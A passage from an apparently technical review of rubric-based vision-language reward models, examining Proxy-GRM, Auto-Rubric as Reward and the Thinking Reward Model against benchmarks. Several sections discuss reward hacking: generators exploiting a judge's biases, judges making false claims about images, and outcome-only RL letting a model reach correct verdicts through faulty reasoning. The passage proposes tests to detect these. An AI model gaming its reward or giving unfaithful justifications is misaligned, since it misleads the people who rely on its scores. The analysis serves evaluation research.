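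The clearest gain is 3.05 points on VL-RewardBench, or 38 more correct answers out of 1,247. Going by the published percentages, 32 of the 38 were in the general category, with three in hallucination and three in reasoning. Almost none of the judge's lead over R1-Reward on hallucination pairs comes from the proxy, although the developers point to that lead and suggest that the proxy makes rubrics more sensitive to factual errors. The judge scored 93.08% on those pairs with the proxy and 92.41% without it, compared with 85.71% for R1-Reward, an earlier judge trained by reinforcement learning.

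On Multimodal RewardBench, the gain is 0.34 points, or about 17 answers out of 5,000. Proxy-GRM beats R1-Reward there by 3.4 points, but it was already 3 points ahead after its initial supervised training, before any reinforcement learning.

The result on the third benchmark is uncertain. The developers' main table shows no change, but their detailed results and discussion give a lower score, 80.59%, for the judge without a proxy. The category scores agree with the lower score, which would make the gain four answers out of 170.

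The developers also compared eight proxies and several amounts of proxy training data on these same benchmarks, then reported the best combination, which probably overstates the gain. When the proxy was trained on 7,500 examples instead of 5,000, the judge's VL-RewardBench score fell to 72.81%, which removes most of the gain. Some benefit seems likely, because all eight proxies raised the judge's score on that benchmark compared with using no proxy, though the weakest added only 0.08 points. On Multimodal RewardBench, five of the eight slightly lowered the judge's score.

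Combining proxies gave much worse results. The best combination, which averaged the rewards from two proxies, reached 62.71% on VL-RewardBench, below the supervised model that training started from. The developers attribute this to conflicting signals. That explanation seems incomplete, because each proxy improved the judge when used alone, and disagreement between them should weaken the proxy signal without affecting the separate reward for the verdict.

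### Why more training made a worse proxy

The judge scored higher on VL-RewardBench with the supervised proxy (75.22%) than with one given further reinforcement learning (73.38%), though such training might be expected to improve a proxy because it rewards right answers. The same happened when the developers used UnifiedReward as the proxy. The judge scored 74.98% with the supervised version and 73.14% with UnifiedReward-Think, its successor trained by reinforcement learning.

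The developers' explanation is that a model rewarded only for its final answer can learn to reach it through a faulty evaluation. A supervised proxy instead learns to reproduce the teacher's evaluation, which applies the rubric step by step. A proxy that has become better at picking the preferred answer without relying on the rubric is a worse test of it, because the proxy may pick correctly even when the rubric is bad.

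The developers did not measure how closely either proxy followed its rubrics, but a study of text judges supports the first part of their account. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges to write a rubric, name a winner on each criterion and then give a verdict. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised preference accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%, while the accuracy of their judgments on single criteria, measured against references built from human reviews, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

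The same study suggests that reinforcement learning does not always harm a checking model. Chen and colleagues also trained a checker that judges two answers on one criterion at a time. Adding reinforcement learning to the checker's supervised training barely changed the average accuracy of the judge it helped to train, which was 79.5% with the addition and 79.7% without it. This checker's task was to judge the criterion itself, so a right answer was a better measure of what its developers wanted than a correct overall preference is of whether a checker followed a rubric.

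### Giving the rubrics to other judges

If the rubrics contain good criteria, they should also help models that had no part in the training. The developers tested this by giving rubrics from several sources to three other judges. The table shows the judges' percentage accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Source of the rubrics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge | UnifiedReward, supervised, as judge |
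|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.89 | 40.02 | 49.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.06 | 43.30 | 51.32 |
| UnifiedReward, supervised | 42.02 | 44.91 | 63.56 |
| Proxy-GRM trained without a proxy | 52.33 | 66.37 | 67.84 |
| Proxy-GRM trained with the supervised proxy | 54.13 | 66.80 | 69.86 |

Rubrics from Proxy-GRM made all three judges much more accurate. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL-32B's own rubrics with Proxy-GRM's raised its accuracy by 23.5 points, but rubrics from a version of Proxy-GRM trained without a proxy already raised it by 23.1. Across the three judges, the proxy reward added between 0.4 and 2.0 points on VL-RewardBench and between 0.5 and 1.1 on Multimodal RewardBench. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the teacher's examples and the ordinary reward for the verdict, although the paper presents the transfer results as confirmation of proxy-guided training.

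One comparison counts in favour of the proxy method. The developers also trained a version of Proxy-GRM with UnifiedReward as the proxy. UnifiedReward reached 68.60% accuracy with that version's rubrics and 69.86% with rubrics trained against the other proxy. So the rubrics do not seem to work merely because they are tailored to the model that rewarded them.

### Does the proxy need the rubric?

The method's third equation and the printed prompt give the proxy the image, the question and both answers as well as the rubric, although the abstract describes it as predicting the preference "using only the rubric as evidence". In the example, the proxy could count three cups, see that there is no spoon and choose answer 1 even if the rubric asked only about spelling. The instruction to follow the rubric makes this less likely but can't prevent it.

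*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes a general problem with testing an explanation by having a second model use it to predict the first model's output. The second model's success is poor evidence about the explanation if it could have guessed the output from the input alone. The remedy is to subtract its accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. If a proxy were right on 75% of pairs with the rubric and 70% without it, the rubric would account for 5 percentage points.

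The Proxy-GRM ablations vary the proxy, its training data, the number of proxies and the form of the reward, but none runs the trained proxy without a rubric or with a rubric written for another question. The developers say they had no direct measure of the proxy's judgment and assessed it only through the judge it helped train.

The nearest evidence comes from the transfer experiment, where supervised UnifiedReward scored 66.10% without generated rubrics, 69.86% with the best ones and 49.00% with those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It therefore responds to rubrics, and bad ones lower its score more than good ones raise it. It was also the second-best proxy on VL-RewardBench. However, 66.10% is the score the developers list for its ordinary judging, so the prompt may have differed in more than the missing rubric. The dedicated proxy may also behave differently.

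GRPO partly limits this problem during training because it compares each output's reward with the group average. A proxy that ignored rubrics would tend to choose the same answer for all seven outputs on a pair. This would add the same number to all seven rewards, leaving their distances from the average unchanged, so the proxy would have no effect on training. Apart from random variation in its answers, the proxy can influence the judge only on pairs where some rubrics change its choice. The objection therefore weakens the proxy more as a measure of rubric quality than as a training signal.

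Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, ran the missing control on text judges. Each judge's base model wrote five rubrics for each of 300 difficult pairs, and GPT-5 rated them. The trained judges then decided the pairs with no rubric, a random one, a highly rated one or a poorly rated one. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Highly rated | Poorly rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
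| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

For most pairs, a typical rubric hardly changed the probability that the judge gave to the right answer. If Proxy-GRM's proxy behaves similarly, many of its successes are not evidence about the rubric's quality. The judges did respond strongly to the best and worst rubrics, but part of that difference comes from how the rubrics were rated, because GPT-5 scored each one partly on how well it separated the chosen answer from the rejected one.

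Visual judges can also perform fairly well without rubrics. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a model that judges from screenshots whether a software agent has completed its task. Removing all rubrics lowered the model's F1 score from 86.6 to 80.7. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which derives its rubrics before deployment, a judge of generated images scored 75.9% without a rubric and 77.5 to 79.2% with one.

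Kawabata and Sugawara build the comparison with no rubric into their training data. They call a rubric *r* helpful only if the margin *m(r)*, the log of the odds that the base model gives to the preferred answer, meets this condition:

$$m(r) > \max(0,\, m_\varnothing)$$

Here *m*<sub>∅</sub> is the margin without a rubric. If the model already gives the preferred answer an 80% chance, its margin is 1.39. A rubric that leaves the chance at 80% does not count as helpful, but one that raises it to 90%, a margin of 2.20, does. If the model starts at 40%, the rubric has to bring it above 50% to count as helpful. Proxy-GRM would reward the rubric that leaves the chance at 80% as fully as the one that raises it to 90%, because the proxy would choose the right answer either way.

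The finished system also learns to label rubrics as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones when judging. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 58.3% with Tulu3 and 78.5% with Qwen3, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for judges that reasoned without rubrics. Adding self-written rubrics to those judges gave accuracies of 52.8% and 75.6%.

Subtracting the score without a rubric doesn't correct for rubrics that give away the answer, a problem *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* also warns about. Proxy-GRM writes its rubric with both answers in view, so a criterion can reveal which one the judge prefers. For example, "The answer should state that there are three cups" lets the proxy pick an answer without looking at the picture. This criterion may be good if there are three cups. But if the judge miscounted, or chose an answer first and wrote the criterion to fit, the criterion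 can still steer the proxy, and it earns the full reward whenever the proxy's choice matches the recorded preference. The rubrics that work best on other judges could include many such criteria.

One way to find out would be to repeat the transfer test with rubrics written from the image and question, before the judge sees the answers. Another would be to hide the image from the proxy and compare how often it succeeds with and without the rubrics. A large difference would show that the rubrics were passing on claims about the image, which a person could then check for accuracy.

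### The part the proxy never sees

Even a perfect proxy would leave the second part of the output, the evaluation, unchecked. Proxy-GRM could write an excellent rubric and then falsely claim in its evaluation that answer 2 counted the cups correctly. The proxy receives only the rubric, so the false claim would not affect the proxy-based reward. The proxy's success also doesn't show that the judge followed the rubric. The reward compares the proxy's choice with the recorded preference, not with the judge's verdict, so the rubric can earn the reward even when the judge chose the other answer.

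The single-criterion checker that Chen and colleagues trained for text judges addresses part of this gap. For each criterion in the judge's rubric, the checker receives the question, both answers and that criterion, and decides whether answer A wins, answer B wins or they tie. It doesn't receive the judge's verdict or the other criteria. The judge's reward includes the share of its criterion-level decisions that match the checker's. A judge that prefers A and therefore awards A every criterion loses credit wherever the checker finds a tie or a win for B.

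With this reward and guidance from reference rubrics, accuracy on single criteria rose to 65.75%, compared with 54.28% for the judge trained on verdicts alone. Preference accuracy also rose, from 74.93% to 76.68%. Removing only the criterion-level reward reduced accuracy on single criteria to 56.45%, so most of the improvement came from checking individual judgments rather than from better rubrics.

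The checker still tests only which answer wins on a criterion, so it does not catch a false reason for choosing the right winner. For example, the judge might say that answer 2 is less accurate because it gets the colour of the cups wrong, when its real errors are the number of cups and the spoon.

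## Auto-Rubric as Reward: criteria tested on known preferences before scoring

Proxy-GRM writes a new rubric for every question, so nobody can read its criteria before it uses them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which researchers at Nanyang Technological University, Ant Group and two other universities released in May 2026, sets the criteria in advance. A VLM drafts them from pairs of images with a known preference, and a separate VLM call tests each draft against that preference. A judge VLM, whose weights stay fixed, then applies the criteria that pass to new pairs. The developers say this makes verdicts more accurate, reduces position bias (favouring an image because of its place in the input) and makes the reward harder to hack.

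### From labelled pairs to one rubric

Auto-Rubric as Reward builds its rubrics from as few as 100 preference pairs from ShareGPT-4o-Image, a collection of images and edits made with GPT-4o. For each pair, a VLM receives the prompt, both images and the preference, and explains the preference as a set of criteria. It drafts five candidate rubrics this way. It is told to write independent yes-or-no criteria that a judge can apply to one image without seeing the other. For the cups pair, where people preferred A, one such criterion would be "The image shows exactly three cups".

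The verifier then receives the pair and one candidate rubric. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred image, *y*⁻ the rejected one and *r* the rubric. The result *v* is 1 if judging by the rubric leads to the known preference, and 0 otherwise:

$$v=\mathbb{I}\big[\mathcal{M}_{\text{verify}}(x,y^+,y^-,r)\ \text{confirms}\ y^+\succ y^-\big]$$

If the rubric fails, another call revises it in response to the verifier's criticism, and the verifier checks it again. The method discards a rubric that still fails after five revisions.

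About 87% of rubrics passed on the first attempt, and the method eventually discarded fewer than 4%. The developers cite both figures as evidence that the process is stable, but repeated attempts make a low discard rate easy to achieve. Even a verifier that answered at random would discard fewer than 2%, because a rubric would have to fail six times in a row. The 87% is more informative, but the method tested each rubric on the pair the VLM wrote it to explain. The verifier also receives both images, so, like Proxy-GRM's proxy, it may reach the right answer without the rubric. The published description doesn't make clear whether the verifier is told which image people preferred.

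A final call merges the surviving rubrics into one text with numbered themes. The abstract uses the phrase "prompt-specific rubrics", and an appendix describes five new rubrics for each input. In the experiments, however, the developers stored one merged rubric for each task and configuration and reused it for every prompt. The *Auto-Rubric as Reward* project page is consistent with this, as it presents reuse as an advantage over a judge that improvises a standard for each comparison. *RubricRL* (2025) had already used a rubric written for each prompt as a reward for image generation, with a VLM scoring each criterion separately. Unlike a rubric shared by all prompts, one written for the cups prompt could name the three cups.

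### One theme applied to a pair of images

The text-to-image rubric that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced has ten themes with four tips each. The theme on textures and materials tells the judge to look for:

- sharp fine textures, such as wood grain, fur or skin, without smearing
- believable materials that don't all look like plastic
- natural flaws, such as dust and scratches
- surfaces that vary instead of repeating a pattern

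Suppose image A shows three red cups on a wooden table that looks like smooth plastic, and image B shows two red cups on a table with clear grain and a few scratches. B does better on all four tips. The judge receives the whole rubric, the prompt and both images, and must rank the images without ties. If the other nine themes don't separate them, following the rubric means ranking B first. People would probably prefer A, because the prompt asked for three cups.

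None of the ten themes covers whether the image contains the objects in the prompt, or the right number of them. The themes are buildings, light, texture, anatomy, composition, artefacts, backgrounds, lettering, colour and fine detail. The developers list the presence of objects and the accuracy of their attributes as examples of criteria, but neither appears in the published rubric. The judge can still choose A because it reads the prompt, but it would then be using a standard that isn't in the rubric.

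The tips also don't follow the form the drafting instructions require. One tip, about balance and "aesthetic harmony", has no yes-or-no answer, and another, to favour images with few artefacts, is a comparison.

The judge gives one overall ranking and doesn't score each theme, so its output doesn't show how much the table's texture counted. It writes its explanation after the ranking, so the explanation cannot have influenced the ranking, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may reason internally before they write anything. The rubric comes before the ranking and can affect it.

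### Accuracy with and without the rubric

The developers measured how often three judges agreed with human preferences. Each cell gives the percentage without the rubric, then with it.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 67.2 → 70.2 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 76.6 → 78.3 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation | 57.6 → 62.7 | 70.5 → 74.7 | 75.1 → 78.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | 59.2 → 65.5 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 77.4 → 79.2 |
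| EditReward-Bench | 54.0 → 57.2 | 57.5 → 61.0 | 61.2 → 63.3 |

The rubric raised scores in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs per task, the gains were 18 to 63 pairs, so the smallest could be due to chance. The scalar model HPSv3 scored 76.9% on HPDv3, and only Gemini with the rubric scored higher. On the generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, even the small Qwen judge with the rubric beat HPSv3.

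These are good results for a method that leaves the judge untrained. The rubric gained 5.1 points on generation and 6.3 on editing, while RationalRewards, built on the same Qwen model, gained 4.8 and 8.6 after training on tens of thousands of pairs. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured slightly different accuracies for the untrained model. *AutoRubric-T2I* offers some independent support, having learned a weighted rubric from 256 preference pairs and reached 62.5% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, also without fine-tuning.

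It is harder to say which part of the method produces the gain. The developers did not run it without the verifier, so there is no evidence that testing the criteria improves them. Nor did they vary the number of labelled pairs, so 100 may be more than the method needs, or too few. They did vary the number of candidate rubrics per pair, using Qwen3-VL-8B on HPDv3:

| Candidate rubrics per pair | Accuracy (%) |
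|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.2 |
| 1 | 69.8 |
| 5 (the default) | 70.2 |
| 10 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 74.4 |

One candidate provides most of the gain that five do, while twenty provide much more. The developers chose five to limit the computation needed for judging. That reason is weak if the judge reuses a stored rubric, because extra candidates would add computation mainly when the rubric is made.

The developers interpret the trend as evidence that each added criterion contributes new information. A long list might also help by making the judge examine the images more thoroughly, whatever the list contains. The experiments don't test a rubric for an unrelated task or a short checklist written by hand, either of which would have been a useful control.

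The experiment with rubrics from other models doesn't resolve this, because every rubric in it came from the same procedure and all of them raised Gemini's accuracy. The reported gains may also be imprecise. Gemini's own rubric raised its accuracy by 3.3 points in this experiment but by only 1.7 in the main results, apparently with the same judge and benchmark, and the paper does not explain the difference.

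### Position bias

To measure position bias, the developers had each judge assess the HPDv3 pairs in their original order and again with the images swapped. The gap Δ is the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta=\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{swapped}}$$

The "with examples" version adds a fixed set of human preferences to the instructions for writing the rubric. Each example contains a prompt, the preferred image, the rejected image and the reason for the preference.

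| Judge | Original order (%) | Swapped (%) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 | 49.9 | 34.6 |
| with rubric | 86.0 | 54.4 | 31.6 |
| with rubric and examples | 90.1 | 79.8 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7 | 56.1 | 32.6 |
| with rubric | 90.2 | 62.0 | 28.2 |
| with rubric and examples | 93.4 | 84.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 61.5 | 30.2 |
| with rubric | 92.2 | 64.4 | 27.8 |
| with rubric and examples | 95.2 | 86.3 | 8.9 |

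Without a rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B's choice changes with the order of the images on at least 34.6% of pairs, even though the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order. GPT-5 and Gemini are only slightly better. The automatic rubric lowers Δ by 2.4 to 4.4 points (the paper reports 3.0 to 4.8), which is too small an improvement to support the abstract's claim that explicit criteria substantially suppress position bias.

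The examples make a much larger difference. They also raise the Qwen judge's average accuracy from 70.2% to 85.0%, about 8 points above HPSv3 on a dataset that HPSv3's developers released. An effect that large from a fixed set of examples needs independent confirmation. Auto-Rubric as Reward leaves this version out of its full table of preference results and never gives the examples to a judge without a rubric. The human preferences may therefore account for most of the reduction, with the rubric adding little.

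Δ can miss position bias. If the preferred image came first in half of the original pairs, a judge that always chose the first image would be right 50% of the time in both orders, and its Δ would be 0. Δ works here only because the preferred image evidently tends to come first in the original HPDv3 order. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests VLM judges in several languages, defines position bias the same way, so a small gap there may also hide position bias.

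Counting how often a judge changes its choice avoids this problem. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) did this with a Qwen model that picked one image from a small set for each of 300 prompts. When the model gave only its choice, it picked the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if its choices had been spread evenly over the positions. Its choice changed with the order of the images on 54.0% of prompts. Replacing the letters A to D with arbitrary codes raised that to 62.7%, so the letters don't explain the bias. On the 46.0% of prompts where the model made the same choice in every order, its advantage over a random choice was 0.123, compared with 0.047 over all prompts. Asking in several orders therefore helps identify the more reliable choices.

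A judge can become less position-biased without becoming more responsive to its criteria. *VisionQ* (2026) compared a trained VLM judge with the model it started from. When the testers shifted the images by one position, the trained judge followed its chosen image on 58% of questions, compared with 37% for the original model. But when they changed the criterion, the trained judge changed fewer of its answers than the original model did. The same could be true of the judges in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*. To test this, one could replace their rubric about texture and light with one about, for example, the number of objects, and count how many verdicts change.

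### From a ranking to a reward

Rubric Policy Optimization (RPO) uses the judge's ranking to train a generator. For each prompt, the generator makes two images and the judge compares them. Each image *y* then receives one of two fixed amounts:

$$A(y)=\begin{cases}+1.0 & \text{if the judge ranks } y \text{ first}\\ -0.1 & \text{if the judge ranks } y \text{ second}\end{cases}$$

The same amount applies to every step the generator took to turn random noise into that image. Training makes the steps behind the winner more likely and those behind the loser slightly less likely. RPO limits how much each update can change the generator and penalises the generator for moving far from its original behaviour.

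A narrow win gets the same reward as a clear one and, as with RationalRewards, the generator doesn't learn which qualities decided it. The ten themes produce a single choice between two images, and training ignores the explanation, although the paper describes RPO as fine-grained supervision across independent dimensions of quality.

The published algorithm also calls the judge only once per pair. Two images from the same generator are often of similar quality, so the order in which they are presented may decide many of these comparisons. Because order is unrelated to the images' content, this should mostly add noise to training rather than bias the generator. Judging each pair in both orders and skipping those with conflicting verdicts would remove much of the noise, but would double the number of judge calls.

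FLUX.1-dev, the text-to-image generator that Wang and colleagues also trained with RationalRewards, improved on every benchmark. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether images contain the objects and attributes in the prompt. TIIF tests how well a generator follows instructions of varying difficulty. The UniGenBench++ column shows results for short prompts.

| Judge used in training | GenEval | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
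|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.66 | 71.09 | 60.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no rubric | 0.72 | 73.81 | 63.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with rubric | 0.74 | 74.92 | 64.17 |
| GPT-5, no rubric | 0.76 | 74.84 | 64.22 |
| GPT-5, with rubric | 0.78 | 76.18 | 65.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no rubric | 0.77 | 75.69 | 64.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with rubric | 0.80 | 76.85 | 65.89 |

The headline result is a rise in GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.80. Runs reported only in an appendix reached 0.77 with Gemini as the judge and no rubric, so the rubric accounts for 0.03 of the 0.14 gain. This small contribution makes sense because GenEval rewards images for containing the right objects, which none of the published rubric's ten themes mentions. The judge must therefore be getting most of that standard from the prompt.

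Still, across nine pairs of training runs covering three judges and three generators, the run with a rubric always scored higher on every benchmark than the run without one. The largest difference on GenEval was for BAGEL, an open model that both interprets and generates images. Training with Gemini as the judge raised its score from 0.82 to 0.87 without a rubric and to 0.92 with one. The gains for the image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, were much smaller. Its score on GEdit-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, rose from 7.54 to 7.79 without the rubric and to 7.85 with it.

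A trained judge may still be the better reward. On UniGenBench++, RationalRewards raised FLUX.1-dev's score to 70.34, or 67.94 going by the category scores, while Auto-Rubric as Reward raised it from the same starting score to 65.89. However, the two teams used different training algorithms and prompts, so the judge may not be the reason for the difference.

### What "verified" covers

A rubric counts as verified if it agreed with a known preference about one pair of images. This check can remove a criterion that favours the wrong image in that pair, but a criterion can also pass by accident. If the preferred image happened to have scratches on the table, a criterion favouring scratches would pass even if people had preferred the image for its three cups.

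The verifier never tests the merged rubric that the judge uses. The benchmarks test it on new pairs, but they measure only the judge's verdicts. Nobody has checked whether the judge's claims about a new image are true. If the judge complained about lettering that B doesn't have, the complaint would look like a proper application of a verified criterion, because the rubric has a theme about lettering. Using the same ten themes for every prompt may encourage such false claims, because the judge has to consider lettering, anatomy and buildings even in a picture of cups on a table.

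### The claim about reward hacking

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* rates the risk of reward hacking as low for its own method, medium for a VLM judge without a rubric and high for HPSv3. These ratings are the developers' opinion, and no experiment tests them. The paper gives several reasons for its low rating. The least convincing is that the judge is frozen, since a frozen judge keeps its blind spots for the whole training run. Scalar reward models are normally frozen while a generator trains on them too, and generators still learn to exploit them.

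Pairwise judging is a better argument, because the generator has no absolute score to inflate and can gain only by producing an image that beats another of its own. But small biases in the judge can still add up. If it slightly prefers the image with more surface detail in every pair, the generator will keep adding detail. The published rubric might encourage this, since it treats dust and scratches as signs of authenticity.

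The developers also say that rewards varied much less during RPO training than in training with ordinary reward models, though they give no figures. RPO almost guarantees this, because every pair produces one reward of 1.0 and one of −0.1, so the average is 0.45 whether the images are improving or getting worse. The usual warning sign, a reward that rises while the images deteriorate, therefore cannot appear.

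The benchmark scores are more useful evidence. GenEval uses an object detector, not the judge, so the gains there show that the generator did more than learn to raise the judge's scores. GEdit-Bench is less independent because GPT-5 scores its outputs and was also one of the training judges. But the benchmark scores rose with and without the rubric. If neither kind of run involved reward hacking, the comparison can't show that the rubric prevented it.

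The strongest part of the case is that people can read the rubric before training starts. Ten themes take a few minutes to read. A reader could notice that none covers the number of objects and add one that does, without retraining the judge. This would fill a gap in the criteria, but it wouldn't fix a judge that doesn't apply them or gets the image wrong.

A direct test would have the judge and human raters choose between images from the generator in training and images from the original generator for the same prompts. They would do this at regular intervals, in training runs with and without the rubric. If the judge's preference for the newer images kept growing while people's preference fell, the generator would be exploiting the judge. If this gap between the judge and people appeared later or stayed smaller with the rubric, that would support the developers' claim.

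## Thinking Reward Model and RubricRM: criteria written for each image

A single rubric used for all prompts can miss what a particular prompt asks for, as the ten themes in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* missed the number of cups. Two reward models from 2026 write new criteria for each case instead. The Thinking Reward Model, which Bai and colleagues released in autumn, asks yes-or-no questions about a single image and then scores it. *RubricRM*, which researchers at Alibaba and Peking University released in August, describes a model that weights its criteria and compares two images. Both models see the images before they write the criteria, so they can respond to unexpected defects, but they can also pick criteria that suit an impression already formed.

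### From questions to a score

The Thinking Reward Model has 9 billion parameters and judges both generated images and edits. For a generated image, it typically writes 8 to 14 questions about prompt alignment, aesthetics and technical quality. It answers each with 1 for yes or 0 for no, and must answer 0 if it is uncertain. It then summarises the answers for each of these three dimensions and gives a final score from 0 to 10. For edits, the dimensions are whether the edit follows the instruction, whether the rest of the picture stays the same, and visual quality.

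Image B in the cups example shows two red cups on a table with clear wood grain. The model might check whether there are exactly three cups (0), whether the cups are red (1) and whether the table looks wooden (1), then give the image a score of 5.5.

The instructions tell the model to base that score mainly on the yes-or-no answers, but also let it consider important issues outside the list. The same answers could therefore lead to a 5.5 or a 7.5, so a reader can't recompute the score from the answers.

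Bai and colleagues describe the model as deciding what to check before it judges anything, but the output format they print puts each answer directly after its question. The model has therefore already judged the first criterion when it writes the second. If it has found the wrong number of cups, that answer can influence which questions follow. Only the summaries and the final score are sure to come after all the criteria.

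### Who reviews the criteria

The training data keep the two steps apart. They cover about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edits. A teacher model drafted a rubric for each case while human experts refined its instructions, and a review checked the rubrics for four qualities:

- coverage: the list includes the number of cups
- atomicity: no question asks about number and colour together
- redundancy: no two questions test the same thing
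- verifiability: looking at the image can settle the question

The teacher then answered the questions and proposed scores, which experts calibrated. The criteria came before any score, so nobody could adjust them to fit one.

It is unclear how much of this work people did, because Bai and colleagues don't say how many of the 48,000 rubrics a person read or how many failed the review. The team also used Gemini to help calibrate the final scores. For generated images, they added other evaluator models because one teacher barely distinguished between images of similar quality.

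When the model is in use, no one reviews its rubrics. It writes the rubric, answers it and scores the image in a single response, so if the rubric omits the cups, nothing corrects the omission before the score is used as the reward. Training on reviewed rubrics should make such omissions rarer, but the team doesn't measure the quality of the rubrics the finished model writes. The reinforcement learning stage doesn't check them either, since it rewards only the final score and the format.

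### Score polarisation

For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues use about 4,000 pairs of images, each with a preferred image. The model scores each image separately, so they need a rule that turns a preference between two images into a reward for their scores. They first tried the Bradley-Terry formula. In its simplest form, the reward is 0.73 when the preferred image scores 1 point higher, 0.95 when it scores 3 points higher and 0.99 when it scores 5 points higher. The reward keeps growing with the gap even when the order is already correct, so the model keeps raising one score and lowering the other, which the team calls score polarisation.

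The formula flattens out as the gap grows, but this offers little protection because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group. Small differences between rewards, such as 0.95 and 0.99, can still produce full-sized updates.

Polarised scores can rank a pair correctly and still make a poor reward for a generator. Suppose two images both show three cups on a table, but the table is convincing wood in one and plastic in the other. If both images score close to 10, the generator learns almost nothing about the table.

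The team's alternative is Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO). The model writes eight assessments of each image, and each score *s* is compared with the average score of the other image, μ⁺ for the preferred one and μ⁻ for the rejected one:

$$r=\begin{cases}\mathbb{I}[\,s-\mu^- > m\,] & \text{for an assessment of the preferred image}\\ \mathbb{I}[\,\mu^+-s > m\,] & \text{for an assessment of the rejected image}\end{cases}$$

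The margin *m* is 0 for edits and 0.05 for generated images, on normalised scores. If normalising means dividing by ten, 0.05 is half a point. If A averages 7 and B averages 6, any assessment that gives A more than 6.5 earns a reward of 1, whether the score is 6.6 or 9.9. Training still favours a wider gap to some extent while individual assessments miss the threshold. Once all sixteen exceed it, they earn the same reward and training no longer favours widening the gap.

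The paper shows that the two rewards produce different score distributions. It doesn't report the accuracy of a judge trained with the Bradley-Terry reward or any results for a generator trained on such a judge, so the practical benefit of PD-GRPO is untested.

*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises its video judge when the gap between its scores for two videos differs from the gap between human ratings. If people rated the videos one point apart on a scale from 1 to 5 and the judge put them three points apart, the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. This requires human scores, not just preferences, but it sets a target for the gap, which a threshold does not.

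### What each stage adds

The table shows the preference accuracy that Bai and colleagues measured, in per cent. "Before training" is Qwen3.5-9B scoring one image at a time.

| Benchmark | Before training | After supervised training | After PD-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, generation, ties left out | 58.9 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| GenAI-Bench, generation, ties half right | 54.6 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation, ties left out | 59.4 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
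| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation, ties half right | 53.5 | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | 30.9 | 53.0 | 58.2 |
| EditReward-Bench | 33.8 | 67.8 | 71.3 |

Supervised training provides most of the gain. PD-GRPO adds 1.1 and 2.1 points on generated images, or 0.7 and 1.1 when ties count as half right.

Ties also affect the ranking. The finished model gives both images the same score on 12.2% of GenAI-Bench pairs and 20.7% of Multimodal RewardBench 2 pairs, and the headline figures exclude those pairs. With ties included, it scores 68.4% on GenAI-Bench, below the 70.8% of HPSv3, a scalar model that should rarely produce a tie.

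For edits, the starting figures of 30.9% and 33.8% are far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that ties count as errors there. If so, part of the improvement may come from fewer ties rather than better judgment. The final 58.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 is well below the 70.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for RationalRewards, though a different treatment of ties could explain some of the gap.

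The model also does well on EditReward-Compass, but that result should be read with caution because the model's training data may overlap with the benchmark. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) builds the benchmark from the instructions in Edit-Compass. Bai and colleagues also took some of their training cases from Edit-Compass, and they don't say whether they removed any overlap.

As a reward, the model improved all three image generators in the tests:

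| Generator | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 74.91 → 80.68 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 70.84 → 77.60 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 0.66 → 0.72 | 72.86 → 78.04 |

Five editors improved as well. BAGEL gained most on ImgEdit-Bench, from 3.37 to 3.91, while FLUX.1 Kontext rose only from 3.65 to 3.79.

The most useful comparison for the Thinking Reward Model is with EditScore-72B, a judge that is eight times as large and uses fixed criteria. The image editor SenseNova-U1.5, trained with each judge under identical settings, scored 4.52 on ImgEdit-Bench with the Thinking Reward Model and 4.51 with EditScore. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within a group had shrunk by 14.9% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50.5% with EditScore, so the smaller judge was still distinguishing between the images.

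This is good evidence that the model is an efficient reward model, but weaker evidence that writing criteria for each image helps, because the judges also differ in their training data and base models. Nobody trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same scores without rubrics, so the effect of the rubrics can't be separated from those differences.

### How RubricRM weighs its criteria

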